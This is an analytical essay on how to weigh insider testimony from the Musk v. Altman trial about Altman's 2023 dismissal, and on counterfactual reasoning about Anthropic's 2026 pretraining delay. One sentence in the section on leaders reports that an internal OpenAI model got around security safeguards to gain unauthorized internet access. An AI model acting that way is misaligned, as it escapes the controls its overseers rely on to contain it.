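Without such a register, outsiders depend on what insiders tell them. Much of insiders' sworn testimony about OpenAI comes from *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, and his company xAI now competes with it. He sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and other leaders had abandoned OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich themselves. Lawyers questioned Sutskever in October 2025, and a jury in Oakland, California, heard three weeks of testimony in April and May 2026.

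### How to weigh a witness

Political scientists who interview senior officials face much the same problem as a jury. In a 2002 article on interviewing elites, Jeffrey Berry warned that interviewees have their own purposes and no duty to be objective. He advised researchers to consult several sources and to ask interviewees to criticize their own case, as opposing lawyers make witnesses do in court.

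Five questions help to decide how much a statement is worth:

- Did the witness see or hear the event? Toner knows firsthand whether anyone told her about ChatGPT before its release. She doesn't know firsthand what Altman said to Murati in private.
- When did the witness first give the account? Murati wrote a list of complaints about Altman's management in September 2022, as Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, reports. She can't have invented them to justify a dismissal that came more than a year later.
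- Did the witness speak under oath? The threat of a perjury charge discourages lies. It doesn't prevent honest mistakes, and it does little about a convenient failure to remember.
- Does the statement help or hurt the person who makes it?
- Could the witness have learned it from another witness?

A speaker's interest can greatly affect how much a statement counts as evidence. Altman testified that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He would have said this whether or not it was true, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the statement barely changes the odds that it is true.

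Todor Markov, one of 12 former OpenAI employees who submitted a brief in the case, had more to lose. He told Fortune (2025) that a Musk victory could cost him a lot of money, because much of his savings was in OpenAI equity. Suppose people in his position would speak up 30% of the time if they had seen something seriously wrong, and 3% of the time if they hadn't. His decision to speak would then multiply the odds that he had seen something seriously wrong by 10.

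Witnesses often have conflicting interests. When Sutskever testified, he owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had reasons not to criticize its chief executive. But he also ran his own new AI company and had his part in the chief executive's dismissal to justify.

Documents from the time need the same scrutiny, because people wrote them with a particular reader in mind. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over 14 hours on the weekend after the dismissal. She told him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you". Toner testified years later that Murati's own conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in their decision, but the texts alone make her look like a bystander.

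Most people also get testimony through a reporter, who can make mistakes. Bloomberg Government reported that Murati recalled Musk "creating chaos" among executives, but according to a Reuters article in The Standard, she was talking about Altman. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, which reproduces a Business Insider report, quotes her as saying "it is about Sam creating chaos," which confirms the Reuters account.

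### What people know about their own motives

A witness can be honest and still be wrong about why she acted. Psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this in 1977. In one of their experiments, shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

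In another experiment, students memorized word pairs. Those whose list included "ocean–moon" were about twice as likely to name Tide when later asked for a detergent brand. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behavior with a plausible theory of why anyone would behave that way. As evidence, they pointed out that outsiders who only heard a description of the situation tended to guess the same reasons participants gave. If that holds for directors, a director's sincere explanation of a vote may be no better informed than the guess of an outsider who has read about it.

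Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 that people can report fairly accurately what they were paying attention to, particularly at the time or soon afterward. Unlike the people choosing stockings, the directors discussed their reasons for dismissing the chief executive with one another beforehand, so they should know which concerns came up. They are less likely to know how much each concern counted, or whether they would have voted the same way without it.

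People also tend to remember a confused week as clearer than it was. 凤凰网科技 reports that in June 2026 Murati said she had been very clear at every point during the crisis about what she needed to do, but Toner remembered her as "remarkably passive".

### One accusation, repeated

Sutskever's 52-page document shows how accounts that seem to come from several witnesses can come from one. After he told the independent directors about his concerns, one of them, most likely Adam D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever said under questioning in 2025 that most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots in the document came from Murati.

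Sutskever had not checked Murati's account. For example, he wrote that Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, for similar behavior. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He also repeated a damaging story about Greg Brockman's previous job without asking Brockman. It "didn't occur to me", he said, because he fully believed what Murati told him.

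In the document, Sutskever suggested other people the directors could talk to, but he didn't know whether anyone had talked to them. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". But some of his complaints were firsthand. He said Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

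Suppose Murati's accusation is three times as likely if Altman misled his executives as if he didn't, and the same is true of Sutskever's. If the two had reached their views independently, the combined likelihood ratio would be 3 × 3 = 9, or 9.5 decibels. But if Sutskever would have repeated whatever Murati told him, right or wrong, his ratio is 1 and the combined ratio stays at 3, or 4.8 decibels.

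Sutskever probably relied partly on Murati and partly on his own judgment. Suppose an independent witness would make the accusation with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. If Sutskever repeated Murati half the time and judged for himself the other half, he would agree with her with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if she is right and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if she is wrong. The likelihood ratio for his agreement is then 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33.

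| How often Sutskever just repeats Murati | His ratio | Combined ratio | Decibels | Probability, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 9 | 9.5 | 90% |
| Half the time | 1.33 | 4 | 6.0 | 80% |
| Always | 1 | 3 | 4.8 | 75% |

Repeating her only half the time removes about three-quarters of the decibels that his account would otherwise have added.

According to Field, Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers cited Murati, Sutskever and Toner against Altman during the trial. A juror who treated these three and Tasha McCauley as independent would multiply four factors of 3 to get 81, or 19.1 decibels. If the other three were only repeating what Murati had said, the correct factor would still be 3.

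Whether the directors believed the accusations matters more for explaining the dismissal than whether the accusations were true. The document shows what Sutskever presented to the directors before they voted, even if some of it was wrong.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

Murati made the accusation most directly related to safety, that Altman wrongly told her the lawyers had excused a new model from review by OpenAI's internal deployment safety board. According to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, *The New Yorker* identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI introduced in November 2023.

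People who discuss this episode often run together four claims that have very different support:

- Altman told Murati that the lawyers had cleared the model. She heard him and testified under oath, though she is the only witness.
- The lawyers had not cleared it. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then the head of the legal department, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". This is secondhand, and Kwon could confirm or deny it. Sutskever included the accusation in his document without asking Kwon.
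- The model skipped the review. Murati said she made sure that it went through the safety board anyway, according to a summary by AI Directory. Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether it had.
- Altman knew that what he said was false. Nobody else can observe that directly. Murati herself described a "misalignment" between Altman and Kwon, which leaves room for a misunderstanding.

The first claim has the best evidence and is the least damaging, while the last two, which would matter most to a jury, have the weakest evidence.

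If Murati did send the model for review, the rule worked as intended, but only because she checked. A technology chief who took Altman's word would have let the model skip review. Without a review requirement, she would have had nothing to check. This is a positive interaction in the terms of the worked example, because the rule depended on a conscientious person to work.

### What the directors saw for themselves

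The directors could judge from their own experience, without relying on Murati, whether Altman kept them informed. Toner testified that she found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Altman wasn't motivated to help the board oversee him.

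Shivon Zilis, who was also on the board when ChatGPT came out, gave a similar account. She said the "entire board" had raised concerns about the lack of communication, which can't be literally true, since Altman was on the board. Her testimony should be treated carefully because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy was also sarcastic about messages that Zilis recalled at the trial but not in her deposition. Zilis had direct knowledge of the lack of communication, though, and Toner, who doesn't work for Musk, agrees with her about it.

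McCauley told the court that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI's nonprofit structure, which she saw as designed to resist pressure from investors. But it relied on the company's leaders to keep the board informed, and she listed Altman's resistance to oversight among her concerns (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). So a director who had worked within the structure thought it depended on the candor of the person it was supposed to constrain.

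Toner had said much the same publicly in a 2024 interview, two years before the trial. She said the board took so long to act because Altman could always produce an innocent-sounding explanation for each incident (Fortune, 2024). The earlier interview makes it less likely that she shaped her story for the lawsuit, but it isn't independent corroboration. She also had a personal grievance. She said that after she published a paper in October 2023 that was more favorable to Anthropic than to OpenAI, Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board. Sutskever confirmed part of this, recalling that he had discussed her removal with Altman and supported it at one point.

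These accounts help explain why a year passed between Sutskever's first concerns and the vote. By Toner's account, the independent directors had doubts of their own for years, but no single incident seemed sufficient. Sutskever told the lawyers that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year but had not thought it feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left for various reasons.

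This is some of the most useful testimony in the case because Sutskever was describing his own plans under oath, and the answer makes him look calculating. While he waited, the rules stayed the same but the board's members changed, which counts against the idea that any board under OpenAI's charter would have dismissed Altman. The testimony should replace the year's delay in the calculation of the rival explanations, because it explains that same year and including both would again count the same evidence twice.

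### Whether the dismissal was about safety

Murati said in her deposition that her criticism of Altman was "completely management related" and not about safety. Her 2022 notes support this, since in them she complained about constant panic, changing priorities and a revenue target of $100 million. This is good evidence about why Murati complained, but she had no vote, and the directors could have acted on her information for reasons she didn't share.

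The new board's investigation reached a similar conclusion. After Altman's return, two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the old board's decision to dismiss Altman "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" and attributed it to a breakdown in trust. The firm also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

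WilmerHale had better access than any journalist, reviewing more than 30,000 documents and conducting dozens of interviews. But its client was OpenAI, which had already taken Altman back, and outsiders can't check the short summary against the evidence. Zilis testified that she worried most about what she saw as the firm's failure to tell the public what really happened. Sutskever, whom investigators interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers but couldn't judge the investigation. The review also relied partly on the same witnesses who later testified, so it is more a second interpretation of their accounts than new evidence.

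The summary and the directors' testimony conflict less than they seem to, because a board can lose trust in its chief executive partly over how he handles safety. The directors mainly complained that they could no longer trust their most important source of information, not that a particular model was about to hurt people. McCauley connected this to safety, saying the board's oversight was in doubt when the stakes were about to get much higher. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* also lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led to the dismissal.

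Two accounts of the days after the dismissal show the directors' priorities more clearly. When Altman asked Murati whether to send the board the employees' letter, she texted back that it wouldn't matter. The directors "don't care if everyone quits", she wrote, but they didn't want Altman's "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence). Sutskever remembered a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner answered that it would be consistent with the mission, and that he disagreed with her.

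Murati wrote her message at the time, and Sutskever gave his account two years later. They may have been describing the same meeting, but each could have heard the directors directly, so his account isn't obviously based on hers. Together they are fairly good evidence that at least one director had strong enough convictions to prefer losing the company to keeping Altman in charge. The rules mattered too, because a director of an ordinary company could hardly have argued that letting it collapse was consistent with her duty.

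### Ties to Anthropic

OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy, suggested a less flattering motive through her questions to Sutskever. She asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, and about the organization's connection to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Sutskever vaguely knew of Toner's association and confirmed the marriage. He thought Toner's paper praising Anthropic was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director.

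He also described a proposal, made on the weekend after the dismissal, to merge OpenAI with Anthropic and put Anthropic's leaders in charge. He didn't know which side had approached the other. He was very unhappy about the idea, but the other directors were much more supportive, and he recalled that Toner was the most supportive. The talks ended quickly because of what he called practical obstacles.

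The merger talks and personal ties are weak evidence that the directors dismissed Altman to help Anthropic. The talks came after the dismissal, when OpenAI urgently needed a leader, and directors who just thought Anthropic was more careful would also have been interested in a merger. People worried about the same risks tend to know one another, so we would expect personal ties whether the directors acted from principle or from loyalty to friends.

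The ties are better evidence about who was chosen for the board. At least one director came from a small circle with strong views about the dangers of AI, and a director from banking or retail might have kept Altman after seeing the same evidence. This fits explanations in which the particular directors mattered, whatever their motives.

### A paid expert and a verdict about dates

Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to explain how nonprofit boards usually behave. He charged his normal consulting rate of $1,500 an hour and estimated that he had earned $300,000 to $375,000, for 200 to 250 hours of work. The fee is a reason for caution, but the conditions attached to his opinions matter more.

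Schizer based his opinion on facts that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him to assume, not on his own investigation of OpenAI. One of those assumptions was that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. If the model did go through review, as Murati reportedly said, Schizer's opinion of a release without one does not apply to the actual release.

His general points don't depend on that assumption. He said that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is among a nonprofit board's most important duties, and that a board may dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission. WilmerHale, working for OpenAI, had concluded that the directors acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Lawyers paid by opposite sides agreed that the directors could dismiss Altman if his conduct warranted it. Schizer went further, saying that a board shouldn't tolerate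 a skipped review or unreliable information from its chief executive. A board can meet that standard without firing the person responsible.

The verdict settled none of these disputes. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took about two hours to decide that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims as untimely. Molo had told the jurors that OpenAI's side couldn't win unless they believed Altman, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. But the jurors decided the case on when Musk sued, so their verdict isn't evidence that they believed Altman.

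The trial was also a poor test of the safety claims. ABC7 News reports that the judge had warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI. Each side chose its questions and video clips to win a dispute about a charity's money, so the lawyers may never have asked some questions that matter for judging whether rules or people explain safety decisions.

### Why one safety researcher left

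Rosie Campbell's testimony helps explain the departures of OpenAI's safety staff in 2024. She worked on a team that prepared for the arrival of artificial general intelligence. She told the jury she had worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the "same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. But she didn't leave until the end of 2024, when she could find no similar work elsewhere in the company after OpenAI told her it was dissolving her team.

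By her account, a management decision directly drove her out. The failed dismissal and the new board may have made that decision easier, but she was in no position to know. One researcher's account also can't establish why almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers had left by then.

Campbell is credible partly because some of her testimony was awkward for the side that called her. When OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's xAI.

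She had also signed the letter calling for Altman's return. She explained that she feared OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Murati and Sutskever had also signed despite their complaints about Altman. The 700 signatures therefore show that employees wanted to hold OpenAI together, or at least to go where their colleagues went, but not how many of them trusted Altman.

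### People who stay silent

Oisín Tansey argued in 2007 that researchers using interviews for process tracing should seek out the people most involved in an event instead of a random sample. This makes sense for a decision by four directors, but it also means that one missing witness can matter a great deal. D'Angelo, for example, could say what he had already concluded when he asked Sutskever for screenshots.

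Some insiders have had financial reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and that those who refused risked losing vested shares, which they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said his shares were about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman apologized and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and OpenAI released most former employees from the promise. Even without such a promise, people who own shares in a private company have a reason not to damage its value.

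When some former employees stay silent, critics can seem rarer or more common than they are. In a hypothetical group of 100 former employees, 20 left over safety. If a contract silences 15 of them while 40 of the satisfied ones speak well of the company, critics make up 11% of the people heard in public. If the company lifts the restriction, all 20 critics may speak while only 10 satisfied people do, and critics make up 67%. The true figure is 20% in both cases. Trial testimony also distorts the picture, because the lawyers decide whom to call.

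It can also be hard to tell why an insider lost their job. A company might say it dismissed a safety researcher for breaking its policy on sensitive information, while she says the real reason was that she had raised safety concerns.

Both sides would have an interest in being believed, and both accounts could be partly true. The researcher may have broken a written policy, and managers may have enforced it more strictly because they disliked what she was saying. The text of the policy and a record of how the company treated others who shared similar information would help show whether the rule or the managers better explain what happened. If the company had ignored the same conduct by employees who raised no concerns, the policy would be a poor explanation.

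A dismissal like this could also frighten other staff out of speaking up, which would make their silence less reassuring. Suppose ten employees would each know about a serious problem if there were one, and each would independently have a 50% chance of speaking up. Silence from all ten would then divide the odds of a problem by about 1,000. If fear cut each employee's chance of speaking up to 5%, their silence would divide the odds by only about 1.7.

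### Which claims testimony can carry

Testimony is most useful on how rules worked in practice, such as whether someone asked for a review or told the board, because a document or a second person can usually confirm what happened. For example, Zico Kolter said that OpenAI's safety committee formally requested two delays. As the committee's chair, he has an interest in making it look effective, but the requests should have left records.

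Motives are harder, although some claims about them hold up well.

| Claim | Main evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rules allowed the board to dismiss Altman | WilmerHale's conclusion, and Schizer's account of a board's powers | Strong |
| Management released ChatGPT without first telling some directors | Toner and Zilis, each from her own experience | Strong |
| An executive had to check Altman's claim about the GPT-4 Turbo review | Murati alone | Moderate |
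| GPT-4 Turbo skipped its safety review | An assumption by Musk's lawyer, against Murati's reported account | Very weak |
| The directors who dismissed Altman had stopped trusting him | Toner, McCauley, the board's announcement and WilmerHale | Strong |
| Sutskever waited until the board was less friendly to Altman | His own unflattering account | Strong |
| Concern about safety decided the vote | Remarks about oversight and AGI, against WilmerHale's summary | Weak |
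| The same directors would have dismissed Altman at an ordinary company | None | None |

The last claim would help most in separating the effect of rules from the effect of people. Toner can report what she knew in November 2023 and what she told the other directors. But if a lawyer had asked how she would have voted on the board of an ordinary company, she could only have predicted her vote, with no special access to the answer.

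## Asking what another leader or board would have done: Anthropic's 2026 training delay

Political scientists have developed rules for making better guesses about decisions nobody made. Anthropic's decision in late 2026 to postpone training its next model is a good case for trying these rules because it is fairly easy to imagine the company going ahead on schedule.

### Rules for imagining a different decision

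Fearon (1991) argues in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* that researchers who can't run an experiment have only two ways to test a causal claim. They can look for real cases that lack the supposed cause, or they can imagine the same case without it. Because there are so few AI companies, anyone explaining a single decision soon has to use the second method.

People may imagine whichever alternative leader suits their view. An admirer of Dario Amodei can compare him with a reckless replacement, and a critic can compare him with another co-founder who would have done the same. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, calls these "counterfactuals of convenience". He also warns about hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was always likely.

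One safeguard is to change as little of history as possible. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin call this a "minimal rewrite", and Levy's example is an assassination attempt that fails. Giving Anthropic a new chief executive in October 2026 would be a fairly small rewrite, but giving it founders who had never cared about safety would be a huge one, since Anthropic would probably not have existed without that concern.

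The change also has to be compatible with the other facts the argument relies on. Fearon, following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, calls this condition cotenability. For example, some scholars blame the First World War on a "cult of the offensive", the belief among European leaders that attackers had the advantage. We can't remove that belief and leave the rest of 1914 as it was, because leaders who thought defenders had the advantage would have faced a different strategic problem, which could also have led to war. Fearon expects specific policy decisions to pass this test more easily than big causes such as nationalism.

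Anyone who says the result would have been different should say by what steps. Levy recommends short-term predictions, and simple arithmetic supports this. If each of an argument's five steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. He also advises checking whether other people would have reacted in ways that put events back on their original course.

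Finally, a counterfactual has implications for other cases, which can be checked. Levy argues that people who reject an implication of their interpretation need to change the interpretation. If Amodei's conviction would have produced the delay under any rules and any pressure, it should have produced caution elsewhere too. Yet he was in charge when Anthropic loosened its safety policy in February 2026. Someone who credits the delay to conviction has to explain this, perhaps by saying that conviction leads to caution only when competition allows it.

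A counterfactual may pass these tests and still not identify an interesting cause. Pascal remarked that history would have been different if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, because Antony might not have been so infatuated. Fearon asks whether her nose was therefore a cause of the First World War. One of his answers is that a cause should make that particular result noticeably more likely, compared with everything else that might have happened. Amodei was a biologist before he moved into AI in 2014, as he mentions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay. Without that move there would presumably have been no delay, but nobody who heard about his new job in 2014 had any reason to expect a delay.

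### Whether the action mattered and whether the person did

People often confuse whether a leader's action changed the result with whether someone else in the same position would have acted differently. The political scientist Fred Greenstein separated these questions in *The Impact of Personality on Politics* (1967). He added that, strictly speaking, the second question is whether we can ignore the actor's personal characteristics, not the actor. His rough test is to imagine how other available people would have behaved in comparable circumstances, which excludes most of the perfectly good or bad leaders people imagine when they argue about chief executives.

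Occasionally one leader replaces another in the same situation, and we can see what each did. *Let Us Now Praise Great Men* (Byman and Pollack, 2001) describes how Prussia was close to losing the Seven Years' War in January 1762 when Elizabeth of Russia died. Her successor, Peter, idolized the Prussian king and immediately made peace. The decision to make peace mattered because Prussia survived, and it mattered that Peter was the one deciding because Elizabeth had kept the same armies fighting.

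We usually can't see what a replacement would have done, so *Do Leaders Matter and How Would We Know?* (Jervis 2013) treats the evidence as a separate question. The political scientist Stephen Dyson accepts that conclusive proof is impossible, since we can't run the same situation again with another leader, but he thinks we can still reason about when leaders are likely to matter. They are interchangeable in routine business and in extreme emergencies, when the "room is on fire", in Jervis's phrase, and everyone runs for the door. In between, there are often several reasonable options, and different leaders will often choose different ones.

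OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in the autumn of 2026, but the two decisions fall in different parts of this range. OpenAI delayed training in September after an internal model got around security safeguards to gain unauthorized internet access, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Many executives would have stopped at that point. Amodei said that no incident lay behind Anthropic's delay. If so, circumstances did less to force the delay, and we can learn more from it about the people who chose it.

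### How much room a leader has

A leader's personality can affect a decision only if rules, rivals, investors and the state leave the leader some choice and the people who might have held the post want different things.

Suppose one possible chief executive would like to delay a model by six weeks, another by two weeks, and a third not at all. The table shows how long each would delay it under different limits.

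| Limits | Wants 6 weeks | Wants 2 weeks | Wants none | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| A rule requires at least 4 weeks | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Investors accept at most 2 weeks | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A rule requires at least 2 weeks and investors accept at most 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The rule in the second row and the investors in the third reduce the effect of personality by the same amount, but the companies in the second row are much more cautious. So we can't infer whether a company was careful from the fact that its leader's personality made little difference. In the third row, the first two leaders behave identically, and an observer would wrongly conclude that they had the same convictions.

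Byman and Pollack propose three conditions under which individuals matter most to the conduct of states:

- Power is concentrated in one person's hands.
- The institutional and outside pressures on the decision conflict or are ambiguous. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982, Britain's Foreign Office, Treasury and defense officials all had doubts about fighting. Margaret Thatcher went to war anyway.
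- Circumstances are changing quickly, so someone who can act decisively has an advantage over a large bureaucracy.

Byman and Pollack drew these hypotheses from a handful of famous cases involving leaders such as Napoleon and Hitler, and they acknowledge that their choice of cases biased several of their claims. The third condition can be reconciled with the burning room, because a fast-changing situation gives a leader more influence if it opens up new options and less if it leaves only one.

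Leaders can also enlarge their own discretion through the institutions they build. Byman and Pollack describe how Ayatollah Khomeini set up a system of overlapping bodies in Iran that worked adequately while he was alive to control it and became chaotic after he died. The founders' special votes at Anthropic are similarly tied to the people who created them.

### What Anthropic decided

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the initial stage of training, in which a model learns most of what it knows. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main paragraph of the announcement, in which Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. Alignment is how well a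 model's behavior matches human values and intentions, and security here mainly means protecting the model's weights, its learned settings, from theft. Amodei called the decision proactive and, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic made several related decisions at about the same time. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. Its existing models stayed on sale. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.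 Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable.

It is not clear who decided on the delay. Amodei wrote "we recently decided", which could mean the managers, the founders or the board. Neither ABC News nor Nolan mentions the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could probably have postponed a model without anyone else's approval, since the safety policy normally leaves such decisions to them. The trustees may have known in advance from their regular briefings, and may also have asked for the delay.

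The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Amodei gave no date for the decision, so it could have come before or after the listing. If it came before, people who bought shares in the offering may not have known about it. A committed leader might still have waited, because the $81 billion raised in the offering made a delay less likely to put the company at risk. A leader who cared only about the share price might also have waited.

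All three of Byman and Pollack's conditions seem to hold. The founders control most ordinary stockholder votes, and the chief executive has a large say over training. New stockholders, competitors and safety researchers were putting conflicting pressures on the company. The company had been public for only days, and its technology was advancing unusually fast. According to ABC News, the research group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. We should therefore expect the choice of chief executive to have mattered, but the conditions alone can't show that it did.

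### The same rules with a different chief executive

Suppose Amodei had fallen ill in October and the board had replaced him, with the charter, trust and safety policy unchanged. Whether Anthropic would still have delayed training depends on who was available to replace him.

The most obvious successor is another co-founder, such as Daniela Amodei. The founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, and in September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he and his co-founders had grappled with the risks of AI since Anthropic began. The successor would also have heard the same advice from the same security and alignment staff. A delay of roughly the same length therefore seems likely. The main weakness of this argument is that it relies on the founders' general outlook, because there is no public record of what the others thought about this delay.

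An executive from an ordinary software company might well have decided differently in Amodei's place. By his account, the delay was voluntary and came from a new, higher standard, so the existing rules presumably allowed training to begin. US competitors are rarely more than a few months apart, which would have given the new chief executive a strong reason to start on time. OpenAI's delay in September suggests that companies under other leaders will also stop after a serious incident, but Anthropic's new chief executive would have had no such incident to justify a delay.

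Someone might object that Anthropic would never have hired such a person. Fearon discusses a similar objection by the philosopher Jon Elster, who thought it illegitimate to imagine a change that our own theories say could not have happened. Fearon replies that we should ask what else would have had to change, and whether those changes would have affected the outcome.

That is a serious problem for this swap. A board that chose someone indifferent to safety would probably have had different members, who might have opposed the delay themselves, so the swap would have changed much more than the chief executive. But the trust has already put business leaders from outside AI on the board, so it is fairly easy to imagine a chief executive who was an experienced outsider and broadly accepted the mission.

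An outsider might have settled on a compromise, such as starting in November with tighter security or delaying by two weeks. The Responsible Scaling Officer could then have objected, or researchers could have threatened to leave, which might have pushed the decision back toward the original one. On balance, the outsider would probably have delayed for less time, if at all.

### The same chief executive in an ordinary company

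Suppose that Anthropic had gone public on 19 November as an ordinary corporation, with Amodei still chief executive and one class of stock whose holders elected the entire board.

He could probably have ordered the same delay. Directors of an ordinary company may spend money to protect its most valuable property, and at an AI company that includes the model weights. A six-week delay to prevent their theft is easy to defend as good for stockholders. Anthropic also kept selling its existing models during the delay. Investors gain leverage when a company needs more of their money, as SoftBank did when it threatened to reduce its investment in OpenAI, but Anthropic had just completed the largest initial public offering on record.

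Stockholders could hardly have organized against Amodei within eleven days either. They would have influenced him mainly through what he expected they might do later, and the rise in the share price suggests he would have had little to fear from them over this decision.

The share price is weaker evidence than it looks, because the investors who pushed it up had bought shares in a company whose founders controlled most ordinary votes. Investors who wanted more control may have stayed away. A company without founder control might have attracted less patient investors, who could have reacted badly to the same essay.

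The assumption that Amodei would still have been in charge is also doubtful. An ordinary board might have replaced him earlier in the year, after he refused the Pentagon's demands and put government business at risk. If so, Anthropic's rules made little direct difference to the delay, but they may have kept Amodei, who announced it, in his job.

The answer also depends heavily on the length of the delay. A six-week delay is easy to justify commercially, but a year-long delay that let two competitors overtake Anthropic would be much harder to defend to ordinary stockholders. The founders' votes and the company's public purpose would then help Amodei more. The case therefore provides little evidence of how well the rules would protect a very expensive decision.

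### How much the delay cost

The expected harm to the company matters because people without much conviction will also make cautious decisions when they have little to lose. Suppose 80% of committed chief executives and 40% of uncommitted ones would announce a delay they expected to do the company almost no harm. The likelihood ratio would be 2, so the announcement would only double the odds that the chief executive was committed. If they expected heavy harm, the figures might be 50% and 5%, and the announcement would raise the odds tenfold.

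Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on 30 November and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. Each founder held about 240 million shares and gained roughly $3.5 billion on paper that day, most of which they have pledged to give away.

One day's price is a poor measure of what the delay cost. Nolan reports that rumors had circulated over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company hadn't confirmed them and some experts were skeptical, but investors may have been reacting to them. The essay also contained a lot of other news that may have affected the price. How much conviction the decision showed also depends on the cost Amodei expected when he made it, and he may have been prepared for the price to fall.

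Amodei described six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where US companies are so close together. But forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think their model slightly underestimates the effect. Research and development continues during the six weeks, so the next training run can start from better methods.

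The forecast is about how much later dangerous AI will arrive, which is closer to Greenstein's question of whether the action mattered, while Amodei was talking about his company's position against competitors. A delay could lose Anthropic important customers and still do almost nothing to postpone dangerous AI, because another company could build it. But the forecasters reasoned that research continues during a delay, which also suggests that the delay hurt Anthropic commercially much less than losing six full weeks of progress would have.

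The cost would be even lower if the company had other uses for its computers. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend the time on their later training. No public evidence settles this. Internal schedules from before November would help, especially if they showed that Anthropic had reserved computers for a run that then didn't happen.

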